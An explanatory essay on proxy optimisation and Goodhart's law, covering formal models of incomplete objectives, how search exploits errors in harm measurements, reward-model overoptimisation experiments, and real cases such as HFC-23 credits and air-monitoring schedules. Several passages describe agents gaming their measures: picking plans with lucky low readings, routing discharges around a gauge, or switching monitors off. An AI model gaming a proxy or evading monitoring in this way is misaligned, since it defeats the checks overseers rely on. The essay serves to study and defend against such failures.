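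The result also depends on the two things being poor substitutes for each other. If people valued them at a constant rate, so that U = o + w, every row in the table would be worth 10 and the agent would do no damage. Someone who accepts weak sustainability holds roughly this view.

A further assumption is that everything competes for the same resources. This can fail, since a software company may have no way to profit from a decline in songbirds. But almost everything people value uses land, energy or matter, so the assumption becomes more plausible as an agent gets better at converting these into one another. Bostrom's paperclip machine is the extreme case, because it could turn almost any matter into paperclips.

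### Why a longer list still fails

An obvious response is to add clean water to the objective. Suppose people also value clean air, a, so that o + w + a = 10 and the utility has a matching third term. Each level can fall as low as −10.

| Instruction | Output | Water | Air | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise output | 30 | −10 | −10 | −44,053 |
| Maximise output with water at 5 or more | 15 | 5 | −10 | −22,026 |
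| Maximise true utility | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 | −0.11 |

Protecting the water halves the loss, but the result is still a disaster because the agent can get the extra output by degrading the air alone. The theorem applies whenever the proxy leaves out at least one thing, so a list with 99 of 100 harms can fail in the same way. The nine planetary boundaries are a much better list than nitrogen alone, but they don't include jobs or homes.

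Even a complete list of what people value may not be enough, because a designer might use a proxy that responds to everything on the list but combines the items too simply. According to Cross and colleagues, whose paper is described next, the philosopher Sven Neth found the model insightful but thought it considered too narrow a range of proxies. In *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026), Neth argues that the harm from maximising proxies raises problems for applying decision theory.

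In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) analyse proxies that include everything people care about but may trade one thing for another at the wrong rate. An agent optimising such a proxy ends on the Pareto frontier, the set of states where nothing can improve unless something else gets worse. They prove that if people consider even one point on the frontier terrible, some proxy of this kind will lead the agent there. In their example, a restaurant agent's proxy includes both the number of meals and customer satisfaction, yet some weightings lead the agent to sacrifice satisfaction completely.

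The water example suggests that using the wrong formula does more harm than getting a weight badly wrong. If the agent has the right formula but multiplies the output term by 100, it stops at about (7.3, 2.7), where true utility is −0.07, a small loss for people. If it instead maximises o + 0.9w, the weights look almost right, but every unit of water it gives up raises its score by 0.1. It therefore keeps going until something stops it, and with a floor of −10 it ends in the last row of the first table. A fixed penalty per unit of water fails for the same reason that a fixed penalty per hectare let the agent clear a whole forest.

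### Freezing the rest or revising the list

One of the two remedies Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer is an agent that leaves everything its proxy omits exactly as it was. Any gain in what the proxy measures is then a true gain, because nothing else has changed.

Requiring an agent to hold unlisted things constant can be too strict to be useful. At (2, 8), all resources are already in use, so an agent that must hold water at 8 can't increase output. If the world starts at (2, 5), with 3 units of resources idle, the agent can raise output to 5 while keeping water at 5. It is also unclear how a designer could tell an agent to hold constant a large set of things that nobody has listed. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect this to remain difficult.

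Their other remedy is to revise the proxy as the world changes. At regular intervals, a person checks the current state and either gives the agent a new proxy or switches it off. This offers no guarantee if the agent wastes resources. Such an agent might ruin a river for a tiny increase in output, so the only safe choice would be to switch it off immediately.

The guarantee is better for an agent that reduces unnamed things only as far as it needs to. With such an agent, the person should name whatever currently adds the most utility per unit of resources. At (2, 8), an extra unit of output is worth about 400 times as much as an extra unit of water, so the person puts output in the proxy. Small moves then increase true utility, and the person can repeat this until the next most valuable thing adds just as much utility per unit of resources, which happens at (5, 5) in the example.

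This works only if the agent is slow enough. If it moves one unit between checks, the person can stop it at (5, 5). If it moves six, it has reached (8, 2) by the first check and undone all the good it did. If it moves eight, utility has fallen to −1 by then. Yearly environmental readings would be far too infrequent for an agent that doubles its output every three months. The agent must also not interfere with the person's ability to change the proxy.

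Combining the two remedies gives the strongest result. At each step, the person says which thing they would value a little more of most and which least, and the agent trades between those two while holding everything else fixed. If output, water and air start at 1, 3 and 6, the agent first trades air for output until both are at 3.5, while water stays at 3. Further rounds bring all three closer to 3.3, the best possible state. The proof also requires that each extra unit of a thing adds less utility than the last and that trade-offs never get easier as the agent pushes further.

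All the versions that revise the proxy assume that people know what matters most at each step, even if they can't include everything at once. A designer who has never heard of nitrous oxide won't add it to the proxy when it becomes the most urgent harm.

### Marklund and colleagues' definition of catastrophe

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that the proxy leaves something out. Marklund and colleagues ask how much a designer would have to specify to make an objective safe. They score every outcome between −1 and 1 by how much the designer truly likes it and define catastrophe by comparing two baselines.

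The higher baseline, called the contemporary value, is the value of a plan chosen with no knowledge of either the world or the designer's wishes. An untrained humanoid robot, for example, will probably just fall over, which is useless but leaves the world about as good as it was.

The lower one, the primordial value, comes from an agent that understands the world perfectly but maximises a goal unrelated to what the designer wants. Such an agent would rearrange the world into something people almost certainly wouldn't like. Marklund and colleagues assume that this value is close to zero and well below the contemporary value.

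A result is catastrophic if it is worse than leaving the world alone by enough to fall below a safety threshold. It need not involve human extinction. Causing a catastrophe in this sense requires competence. For example, a coding agent for an electricity grid that acts at random will struggle to get a single change accepted, so it can hardly cause a blackout.

### How much information a safe objective needs

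Their main theorem gives the minimum information about the designer's wishes that an objective must carry if a fully capable agent is to stay above the threshold:

bits ≥ (1/p) × D

D = v log₂(v/b) + (1 − v) log₂((1 − v)/(1 − b))

Here v is the safety threshold, b is the primordial value plus half its standard deviation, and p is the highest attainability of any outcome. An outcome's attainability is the chance that a capable agent could bring it about if it tried, averaged over the worlds the agent might be in.

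D reflects how hard it is to pick out a safe outcome. If only one outcome in 2¹⁰⁰⁰ is safe, it takes about 1,000 bits to identify one, and D is roughly 1,000v.

The factor 1/p is there because the agent needs a list of safe outcomes. An outcome in this model is an entire course of events, including the weather and what other people do, so the agent usually can't bring about a specific one. If each outcome on the list has a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable, the agent will go through about a million before it finds one it can reach.

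With v = 0.5, b = 0.01 and p at one in a million, D is about 2.33 and the bound is about 2.3 million bits. That sounds large, but it is only 290 kilobytes, about the plain text of a short novel. Other values of b and p change the result enormously:

| b | p | Minimum information |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 in a million | 290 kilobytes |
| 0.01 | 1 in a billion | 290 megabytes |
| 1 in 2¹⁰⁰⁰ | 1 in a million | 62 megabytes |
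| 1 in 2 to the power of 8 trillion | 1 in a million | 500,000 terabytes |

The last row is similar to the case Marklund and colleagues describe. They suggest that describing one outcome for a coding agent might take terabytes, and that the agent might need millions or billions of alternatives. Nobody has measured these quantities for a real system, so the theorem is more useful for showing what the feasibility of safe objectives depends on than for showing that they are infeasible. The bound is also only a minimum, so an objective that carries more information can still be unsafe.

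The argument explains why fixing problems one at a time is unsatisfactory. Once designers identify a particular bad outcome, they can usually change the objective to exclude it. Marklund and colleagues accept this, but say the difficulty is the number of bad outcomes nobody has thought of.

### When a little optimisation helps

They also prove a more hopeful result, which they call Goldilocks' law. Even if a designer can supply only a tiny amount of information about what people want, some proxy combined with some low level of optimisation pressure gives a better result than the contemporary value. The only condition is that some of the best uninformed plans turn out better than others.

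In their model, the agent chooses at random among plans that look equally good to someone with no information. Optimisation pressure, λ, shifts the odds towards plans with high proxy scores, and each plan's probability is proportional to e^(λ × score). Suppose there are 1,000 such plans:

- 900 change little, with a true value of 0.5 and a proxy score of 0.
- 99 are useful, with a true value of 0.9 and a proxy score of 5.
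- 1 is disastrous, with a true value of −1 and a proxy score of 6.

| λ | Expected true value |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.54 |
| 1 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 0.58 |
| 5 | −0.24 |
| 10 | −0.99 |

At low pressure, the agent mostly finds useful plans because they outnumber disastrous ones 99 to 1. At high pressure, the disastrous plans' slightly better score outweighs their rarity, even though the proxy is the same in every row.

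The theorem proves that a good setting exists, but it doesn't show how to find it. The best λ depends on the true values, which the designer can't write down. Limiting the agent also gives up some of the benefits that made a strong optimiser attractive. Developers already apply limits of this general kind when they keep a language model close to an earlier version during training, or stop training early.

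### How well the premises hold up

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, a 2026 analysis of the ways AI could fail, warns against reading too much into results like these, noting that not every proxy becomes harmful and that stronger optimisation doesn't always make things worse. The outcome depends on the measure, the choices available and the environment. Marklund and colleagues' catastrophe argument depends heavily on three assumptions.

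The least realistic assumption is that the values of different outcomes are independent. If this were true, an agent that learned a poisoned river is bad would learn nothing about the value of a river with slightly more poison in it. Marklund and colleagues therefore extend the theorem to outcomes that fall into known groups, where all outcomes in a group have the same value but knowing one group's value doesn't help predict another's. They argue that this hardly helps, because similar outcomes are likely to be about equally attainable, so an agent that can't reach one member of a group probably can't reach the others.

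That reply seems too quick, because an agent may have no chance of producing one exact future in which the river stays clean, yet be almost certain of producing some such future, for instance by shutting the plant. If it can always reach a particular group of futures, p is 1, and the bound in the first row falls from 2.3 million bits to 2.3 bits. Finding a suitable group is hard. "Futures with a clean river" is too broad, because some of them include a ruined climate. The group would have to cover everything people care about and still be easy to reach.

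How well an agent's idea of human values generalises to new situations is a separate, mostly empirical question, but Cross and colleagues prove that testing can't settle it completely. In one of their models, the designer checks how often the agent's values differ noticeably from people's. However strict the check, some set of values passes it and still ranks the worst possible state as the best. They construct one by adding a very narrow spike to people's own values at the worst state. They concede that an agent wouldn't naturally learn such values, and that they have shown only that such values exist, not that they are likely.

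The objective in the theorem is also fixed before the agent learns about the world. In practice, people can correct an agent, and an agent can ask when it is unsure. Marklund and colleagues regard continually updating the objective as a promising remedy and leave its analysis to future work, but it may need a lot of communication. In *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, Nayebi (2025) studied how many messages people and AI agents must exchange before they roughly agree about a set of objectives. With one objective, one person and one AI, the number of messages that guarantees agreement grows in proportion to the number of possible states of the task. A task with 50 yes-or-no features has about 10¹⁵ states. But Aaronson showed earlier that if the two start with the same beliefs, the number needn't depend on the size of the task. An agent that already shares most of our background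 assumptions may therefore need far less correction.

Finally, the theorem assumes an agent that knows its world perfectly and always finds the plan with the highest score, which no current system does. Many systems are trained for a limited time and then used without further learning, and Marklund and colleagues say it is still an open question when such systems are safe. As agents improve, they come closer to meeting the assumption, so their current limitations are a poor basis for long-term safety.

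### What a broad harm cap would change

A broad harm cap would limit an agent's total effect on the world, including effects nobody has listed. It is the most direct response to an incomplete objective because it restricts how much the agent can reduce anything the objective leaves out. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, this works like raising the minimum level to which each omitted attribute can fall.

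Such a cap would also make the assumption of independent values less damaging. "Futures in which nothing people depend on changes much" is roughly the kind of group that would make the information bound small. People can describe it briefly, and an agent can usually reach it by doing very little. The cap makes extreme ability less dangerous too, since the agent can't carry out the drastic plans it might find. But it doesn't help if the agent finds harms that the cap's indicator misses.

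The cap is part of a fixed objective, so it doesn't remove that assumption. But a limit on how much the agent can change each month would give people time to notice a problem and revise the objective, as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's updating scheme requires.

Even with a limit on total change, the harm depends on what the agent changes. Suppose output, water and air start at 2, 7 and 1, the objective is output alone, and the cap lets the agent take at most 3 units from everything else combined. If it takes all 3 from the water, utility improves from −0.5 to −0.4. If it takes them from the air, which is already scarce, utility falls to −7.4. That is far better than the −44,053 that an agent with no cap could cause, but the cap gives the agent no reason to choose the water.

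## How search exploits errors in measured harm

A cap can fail even when it covers the right harm, because every measurement has some error. If an agent compares many plans and keeps the one that looks best, it will tend to keep a plan whose measured harm is too low, even if the errors don't favour the agent on average.

### Passing by luck

Suppose the fertiliser agent has a cap of 25 units of harm and runs a small trial to estimate the harm from each plan. The estimates are right on average, and their errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2 units. Suppose every available plan would actually cause 29 units of harm, two standard deviations over the cap.

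A plan passes only if its estimate is at least 4 units too low, which has a probability of 2.3%. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one of n plans passes is 1 − (1 − 0.023)ⁿ.

| Plans tested | Chance that at least one passes |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3% |
| 10 | 21% |
| 100 | 90% |
| 1,000 | Over 99.99% |

The agent can exploit measurement errors without deceiving anyone. It can test 100 plans, choose one with a reading below 25 and report that reading accurately, and the plant will still do 29 units of harm. Testing the same plan 100 times and keeping the lowest reading has the same effect. An inspector who sees only the chosen reading may take it as good evidence of compliance, so the designer should make the agent record every test.

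The calculation assumes that the errors are independent. If all the trials share one badly calibrated sensor, the plans pass or fail together, and the chance stays at 2.3% however many the agent tests. Real errors are probably part shared and part independent. But a good optimiser can learn which kinds of plan get low readings and try more of them instead of testing at random, so it may need far fewer than 100 tests.

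### How large a margin the designer needs

The designer can leave a safety margin by approving only plans with readings well below 25. The hardest plans to catch are those whose actual harm is just over the cap. The table assumes that every plan tested is like this, and shows the margin that limits the chance of approving any of them to 5%. The errors in the power-law column require the same 5% margin for a single plan, but an error twice as large is only eight times rarer.

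| Plans tested | Margin with normal errors | Output if the reading is accurate | Margin with power-law errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3 | 47 | 3.3 |
| 10 | 5.1 | 45 | 7.0 |
| 100 | 6.6 | 43 | 15 |
| 1,000 | 7.8 | 42 | 33 |
| 1,000,000 | 10.6 | 38 | 326 |

If the errors are normally distributed, the plant can keep a margin and still make most of its output. Even after a million tests it can make 38 units, compared with 50 if the gauge were perfect, because the largest of n normal errors grows only as about σ√(2 ln n), where σ is the standard deviation. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) use this standard result in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*.

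Power-law errors are much worse. *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (2026) derives the typical size of the largest of K such errors, which grows as K^(1/α), where a smaller α means large errors are more common. The table uses α = 3, so searching a thousand times as many plans requires ten times the margin. At 1,000 plans the margin is already larger than the cap, so the designer would have to reject every plan.

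### Four kinds of failure

Passing by luck is a case of what Manheim and Garrabrant call regressional failure, one of four kinds they distinguish. Selecting plans by an imperfect measure also selects for the gap between the measure and the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant say no choice of measure avoids this, but a designer can correct for it. *Embedded Agency* (2019) suggests using Bayes' rule to combine a plan's measurement with what people already know about plans of that type.

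Suppose the true harms of the available plans average 29 with a standard deviation of 4, and the gauge's errors still have a standard deviation of 2. If both are normal, the best estimate of a plan's harm is

29 + (reading − 29) × 4²/(4² + 2²)

A reading of 23 then implies a harm of about 24.2, which is within the cap. If the true harms vary by only 1 unit instead of 4, the same reading implies 27.8. If every plan does exactly 29 units of harm, the designer learns nothing from the reading. The correction works however many plans the agent tests, provided the designer has these figures right.

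Extremal failure happens when optimisation pushes the world into conditions where the usual relationship between the measure and the goal no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than it was built for. A formula can fail in the same way. Suppose engineers observe the original fertiliser plant only at outputs between 10 and 20 units, and fit the line h = 0.3y − 2. Within that range the line is never wrong by more than 0.25. But at an output of 90 it gives a harm of 25, when the true harm is 81. *Embedded Agency* points out that extremal failure is harder to anticipate than bad luck. More data from ordinary operation wouldn't reveal it.

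In causal failure, acting on the measure changes its connection to the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant describe a regulator who uses a model of wind speeds to decide where to build windmills. The model may be correct, but enough windmills in one area will slow the wind there. In a simpler, invented case, fish numbers in a river are a good sign of clean water. An agent that has to keep the fish count up can release farmed fish every week, and the count will no longer be a reliable sign of clean water.

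Adversarial failure involves another party with a different aim. Suppose an agent must offset its damage by paying landowners to restore wetlands. Some landowners could drain healthy wetlands to collect money for restoring them. From the designer's point of view, the agent itself can be the adversary, as when it routes discharges around the gauge.

The four kinds of failure often occur together. A more precise gauge would reduce regressional failure, but wouldn't stop the agent from releasing fish or the landowners from draining wetlands.

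### Light and heavy tails

The harm from selection depends largely on whether the errors have a light tail, like the bell curve, or a heavy one, like a power law. Heavy tails are also called fat tails, as in Weitzman's argument about climate change.

Suppose each plan's score is its true quality plus an error, and one plan scores 10 points above average. If quality and error both follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the high score probably comes from both. An even split, with 5 points from quality and 5 from error, is about 72 billion times as likely as 10 points from error alone. If the errors instead follow the power law from the margin table, 10 points from error alone are about 17,000 times as likely as the even split, so the plan with the top score is probably an average plan with a huge error.

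El-Mhamdi and Hoang worked out what happens for several combinations, assuming that the error is independent of the goal:

| Distribution of the goal | Distribution of the error | Effect of selecting more strictly |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | The goal keeps improving |
| Even between 0 and 1 | Exponential | The goal improves, then levels off |
| Even between 0 and 1 | Power law | The goal improves, then falls back to the average for unselected plans |
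| Power law | Power law with a thinner tail | The measure becomes an excellent guide |
| Power law | Power law with a thicker tail | The measure eventually becomes negatively correlated with the goal |

Their results suggest that a high correlation is weak protection against heavy-tailed errors. As a rough guide, they say that when a measure has a correlation of 0.9 with the goal, selecting more strictly than about the top half of plans may be counterproductive, and that selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. The guide is quite pessimistic for some distributions. In one example where both the goal and the error follow power laws, selection did harm only from about the top 1 in 4 million, although the threshold implied by the guide was about 1 in 256.

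Search can lead to worse outcomes if the error depends on the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case where the errors average zero and have the same variance at every level of the goal, but extreme errors are most common for the worst outcomes. Strict selection on the measure then makes the expected value of the goal fall without limit. A river gauge could have a milder version of this fault if it worked well in fairly clean water but sometimes clogged and read low in very dirty water. An agent searching for low readings would find plans that make the water dirty enough to clog the gauge.

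Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption of independence and analyse two cases. In the first, the goal and the error are jointly normal. If the variance is a for the goal and b for the error, their covariance is c, and the agent considers only plans scoring above a high threshold m, the expected goal is approximately

m × (a + c)/(a + b + 2c)

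With a = 4, b = 1 and c = 0, this is 0.8m, so 80% of the apparent improvement is real. The goal keeps rising, even though the measure gradually stops distinguishing between the best plans. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this benign. They assume the goal varies more than the error (a > b), which ensures that a + c is positive. Without that condition, normal errors can be harmful too. With a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, the expected goal falls by 0.25 units for every unit the threshold rises.

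Their other case has a light-tailed goal and a power-law error, with large errors most likely when the goal is low. Stricter selection pushes the goal towards zero, its minimum. This happens faster when the error has a lighter tail, because in this model a very large error is then even stronger evidence of a low goal. So a designer can't judge the danger from the thickness of the tail alone. Majka and El-Mhamdi don't analyse dependent errors when the goal has a heavy tail.

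*Take Goodhart Seriously* applies these results to general-purpose AI. It argues that developers can't write down what people really want, so they can't know how the error is distributed or find the point where further optimisation becomes harmful. The error can also grow in any of the many respects the measure leaves unconstrained, so the paper treats serious failure as a plausible default. It therefore recommends a firm limit on optimisation, such as stopping training early or restricting model size, though it accepts that the proofs cover only specific distributions.

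This argument is stronger for measures of what people want than for measures of nitrate in a river. Engineers can compare a nitrate gauge with laboratory tests and study how it fails. But testing can't easily rule out rare errors. If 1,000 tests find no gross error, the true rate could still be about 3 in 1,000, and an agent searching a million plans might come across about 3,000 gross errors.

### An experiment with reward models

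The best-known measurements of this effect come from language models. Developers can't ask people to judge every answer a model gives during training, so they often train a reward model to predict which answer a person would prefer, then optimise the language model against its scores as a proxy for human judgement.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, needed a known true score to compare with the proxy, but collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive. They instead used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) to label 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of these pairs, then optimised against the proxies and measured how the gold score changed.

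They used two methods of optimisation. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks one, much as the fertiliser agent tests n plans and keeps the lowest reading. The other method was reinforcement learning. They measured how far each method moved the model's behaviour from its starting point by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. For best-of-n this is ln n − (n − 1)/n. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, these curves fitted the gold score R:

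Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

α and β depend on the proxy's size and training data. Both curves rise and then fall. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the best-of-n score peaks at 1.25 when n is about 1,400, and falls to about 1.16 by n = 60,000. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000 and then tested it up to 60,000, so its good fit there was a real prediction.

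Independent normal errors can't explain the fall, because with such errors the gold score would keep rising with the proxy score. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to extremal failure. For example, a proxy trained on examples in which longer answers were better may give high scores to answers that are much too long. The researchers didn't expect to see adversarial failure, because their models weren't capable enough to manipulate the proxy deliberately, and they warn against extrapolating their curves to models that are.

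Larger proxies and more training data improved the results, though proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A larger language model didn't exploit the proxy more than a smaller one, whereas in the experiments by Pan and colleagues, larger networks found harmful plans that smaller ones missed. However, Gao and colleagues compared only two model sizes. Their set-up also leaves out any difference between what people choose when they compare answers and what they really want.

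### What later experiments found

The same pattern appears without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train a language model directly on people's preferences and found that the curve for reinforcement learning also fitted their results well. Correcting for the length of answers didn't solve the problem.

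Aouad and colleagues asked how much optimisation a given amount of data can support. They used a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. The best gain in true score grew roughly as

√(min(ln M, K))

where M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and K is the allowed KL divergence. Once K exceeds roughly ln M, more optimisation brings no further gain and risks exploiting the proxy's errors. By then extra data helps only slowly, since doubling the gain would take roughly the fourth power of the number of comparisons. The formula explained 95% to 99% of the variation in the best gains, although for the smallest proxy a simpler one based on ln M did about as well. If the result carries over to measures of harm, designers should let an agent search harder only when they have more data on how well the measure works.

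Optimisation can also be useless without doing harm. *Better Call Reward* (2026) trained a model on legal questions with a proxy that rewarded surface features of its answers. Over about 15,000 scored answers, the true score stayed near zero while the proxy score rose from −0.5 to 1.7, so someone watching only the proxy would have seen steady progress.

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) notes that optimising an imperfect proxy doesn't always make the true score rise and then fall. It cites an analysis by Khalaf and colleagues in which the true score can also rise throughout, fall from the start, or fall and then recover. The search method matters too. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) shows that best-of-n avoids the most severe failures for a class of moderately heavy-tailed rewards, whereas reinforcement learning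 with a KL penalty may not. A likely reason is that best-of-n can only choose among answers the original model would write. Reinforcement learning can make an answer with an enormous proxy score slightly more likely while barely increasing KL divergence.

A proxy that does better in ordinary tests may still fail under optimisation. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes reward models that reason before giving a score. They did better than simpler ones in validation tests, but the advantage shrank and often reversed when developers trained other models against them. The survey also reports that retraining reward models on fresh human feedback slows the problem, but helps less each time. Gao and colleagues' formula also predicts diminishing returns. If developers split the same amount of optimisation into k rounds and retrain the proxy before each, the final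 score rises by βd ln k, so going from one round to two helps as much as going from ten to twenty.

### When a flawed measure is good enough

Some errors don't get worse with search. If a gauge always reads 5 units too low, it still ranks plans correctly, so *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* is right that choosing the best of many plans does no harm. The error does matter under a cap, because an agent limited to 25 units of harm can do 30. But the excess stays at 5 however hard the agent searches, and the designer can remove it by recalibrating the gauge.

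Averaging also helps when errors vary from reading to reading. If the agent takes four independent readings of each plan that does 29 units of harm, the standard deviation of the average falls from 2 to 1. The chance that at least one of 100 such plans passes then drops from 90% to 0.3%, but with 10,000 plans it rises to 27%. Aouad and colleagues note that combining several reward models can reduce over-optimisation, as can marking down answers whose scores are uncertain, which is known as pessimism.

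An independent check is more robust to a wide search if the agent can't keep testing plans against it. Suppose the agent tests 100 of the 29-unit plans, picks one that passes, and submits it to an inspector whose gauge is equally accurate but has separate errors. That plan has only about a 2% chance of passing the inspector's test too. But if the agent can keep submitting plans until one succeeds, the chance that at least one passes both gauges is 5% with 100 plans and 99% with 10,000. So the designer should limit the number of submissions and investigate failures, instead of just asking for another plan.

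The best case is an error with a firm upper bound. If the gauge never understates harm by more than 4 units, a limit of 21 on the reading keeps true harm at or below 25, however many plans the agent searches. The plant can still make about 46 units if the reading is accurate. The bound has to hold for every plan the agent might find, so a good record on tested plans isn't enough to establish it. Conservation of matter can sometimes establish such a bound. If a plant fixes 100 tonnes of nitrogen, ships 90 in its products and stores none, no more than 10 tonnes can have escaped from the plant, whatever the river gauge reads.

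## How organisations and AI agents have behaved under targets and limits

Under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, several chemical plants earned money by creating a waste gas and then destroying it. A nitrogen balance is hard to cheat because nitrogen can't be created.

### Paying factories to destroy a waste gas

HFC-23 is a by-product of making the refrigerant HCFC-22. Over 20 years, a tonne of it warms the climate about 12,000 times as much as a tonne of CO2, according to Carbon Brief's *Russian industry paid to increase emissions under UN carbon credits scheme*. A plant that destroyed the gas could earn one credit for each tonne of CO2 equivalent and sell the credits to buyers who wanted to emit more. Carbon Pulse's *HFC-23 CDM projects may not be that bad after all, study suggests* reports that plants in developing countries could destroy HFC-23 for less than €1 per tonne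 of CO2 equivalent, while credits peaked above €24 in 2008. At that peak price, a plant that made an extra tonne of the gas and destroyed it would have gained more than €270,000.

*Perverse effects of carbon markets on HFC-23 and SF6 abatement projects* (Schneider and Kollmuss, 2015) examined the Russian plants that earned credits for destroying HFC-23 or sulphur hexafluoride, another powerful greenhouse gas. All of them raised their waste gas to unprecedented levels once they could earn more credits by producing more of it. Carbon Pulse's *Three-quarters of JI offsets unlikely to have led to GHG cuts* reports that three large projects had removed safeguards from their project documents in 2011. At least two plants made more waste gas without a corresponding rise in their main product, according to Physics Today's *Loophole exploited in carbon-credit facilities* (2015). Kollmuss told reporters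 that the researchers couldn't prove fraud, and a Russian carbon-market expert rejected the accusation (The Daily Star's *Carbon credits like ‘printing money’*).

The extra gas did harm even though the plants destroyed it. Suppose a plant that normally makes and destroys 100 tonnes of HFC-23 makes and destroys 200 instead. No more HFC-23 reaches the air, but the plant has about 1.2 million extra credits to sell, and the buyers can emit another 1.2 million tonnes of CO2. Measuring the destroyed gas perfectly wouldn't have prevented this, because the incentive itself was flawed and paid plants to destroy gas that nobody needed to make.

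Plants can also distort a safeguard that pays them only for the amount of waste they produced before the scheme began. The study that Carbon Pulse describes found that some plants in developing countries increased production in 2001–2004, the years that set their baselines, and later received too many credits. Other plants received too few, and the two errors may have cancelled out. An earlier study, *Perverse incentives under the CDM*, found that plants in the same scheme made significantly less HFC-23 in periods when they couldn't claim credits for it. So the plants probably responded to the incentive, but the total damage is in dispute.

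Credits can also represent real reductions, although Kollmuss, Schneider and Zhezherin (2015), in *Has Joint Implementation reduced GHG emissions?*, judged that about three-quarters of those in the scheme that covered Russia were unlikely to. Of the six largest project types they assessed, only one had high environmental integrity overall: removing nitrous oxide from nitric acid production, a common step in making nitrogen fertiliser.

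### Cleaner air on the days that count

The US Clean Air Act limits fine particles in outdoor air. Factories in counties that exceed the limits face stricter rules, and the counties can lose federal highway money. Many monitoring sites sample the air only one day in six, because daily sampling costs about $41,000 a year per site, compared with $21,000 for the six-day schedule. The Environmental Protection Agency publishes the sampling dates in advance.

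Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite readings from 2001 to 2013 to compare pollution on monitored and unmonitored days around sites that sampled the air one day in six. Particle pollution was 1.6% lower on monitored days. Weather and traffic don't follow a six-day cycle, so the difference probably comes from people responding to the schedule. The gap disappeared when a site stopped monitoring, and there was no gap around sites that sampled every day.

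The response was larger when a county had more to lose. The gap was over 7% when a county's recent readings were close to the legal limit, and almost zero when the same county's air had been good. Local governments seem to have played some part, as those in 346 cities and metropolitan areas were 10% more likely to issue a public air quality warning, which asks people to pollute less, on a monitored day.

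Particle concentration is a sensible indicator of harm, but it failed in this case because everyone knew the sampling days in advance, which made the sample a poor guide to the whole year. If particles at ground level followed the satellite readings, a county with a 7% gap all year would have a measured average about 6% below the true one. It could have a true average of 15.9 micrograms per cubic metre and still appear to meet the annual limit of 15.

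Cities achieved only a few per cent because they had to persuade many drivers and firms to cooperate. An agent that runs a plant could move all its dirtiest work to unmonitored days. Random sampling would prevent this. The agency avoided it because of the administrative cost, but a designer could have software pick the sampling times and hide them from the agent.

Keeping the timing of measurements secret doesn't help if the agent can switch the monitor off. Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021), in *What’s Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, tested more than 1,300 US monitors for strategic shutdowns and found clusters of suspicious monitors in 14 metropolitan areas.

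### A catch limit for fish that weren't there

After almost 500 years of fishing, catches of northern cod off Newfoundland and Labrador peaked at about 800,000 tonnes in 1968 and then collapsed. *Independent Review of the State of the Northern Cod Stock* (Harris, 1990) recounts that in 1977 Canada took control of the waters out to 200 miles and adopted a rule that would let boats take about 20% of the fishable stock each year.

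To turn 20% into tonnes, somebody has to estimate the stock. Government scientists had two indicators, their own research surveys and the catch rates of commercial boats, and the surveys always implied fewer fish. Baird, Bishop and Murphy write in *Sudden Changes in the Perception of Stock Size and Reference Catch Levels* that the scientists usually chose a figure about midway between the two, with no justification for the weighting. Catch rates more than tripled between 1978 and 1985, partly because the fleet became more efficient. For example, if the number of fish falls by 20% while better equipment doubles what a boat can catch from a given stock, the catch rate rises by 60%.

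The scientists also had reason to believe a very high survey result in 1986. Surveys in 1984 and 1985 had found few cod, but the scientists suspected that unusually cold water had made the fish harder to catch. Later analysis suggested that they were right about those two surveys, but that the 1986 result was badly wrong.

By 1990, Baird and colleagues had cut their estimate of the 1986 stock to about 60% of the figure they gave in 1987. With that error, a limit set at 20% of the estimated stock allows about 33% of the actual stock to be caught. Harris, who led the independent review, concluded that the death rate of cod from fishing had been at least double the planned rate since 1977. He also thought that inshore fishermen's growing scepticism should have prompted more careful checks.

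After an earlier estimate of Eastern Canada's cod stock proved wrong, the corrected estimate in early 1989 implied a catch of 125,000 tonnes under the existing rule. The actual limit was 235,000 tonnes, which scientists' calculations suggested would keep the stock about the same size for a year. In 1992 the government closed the fishery, expecting the stock to recover in two years. Schijns, Froese and colleagues (2021) reported in *Five centuries of cod catches in Eastern Canada* that it was still in a critical state almost 30 years later.

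Scientists still debate how much the catch rates were to blame. *Did over-reliance on commercial catch rate data precipitate the collapse* notes that researchers haven't checked all the supposed lessons of the collapse against the data. But the gap between 125,000 and 235,000 tonnes doesn't depend on that debate. Better measurements wouldn't have been enough if the people who set the limit were unwilling to follow them.

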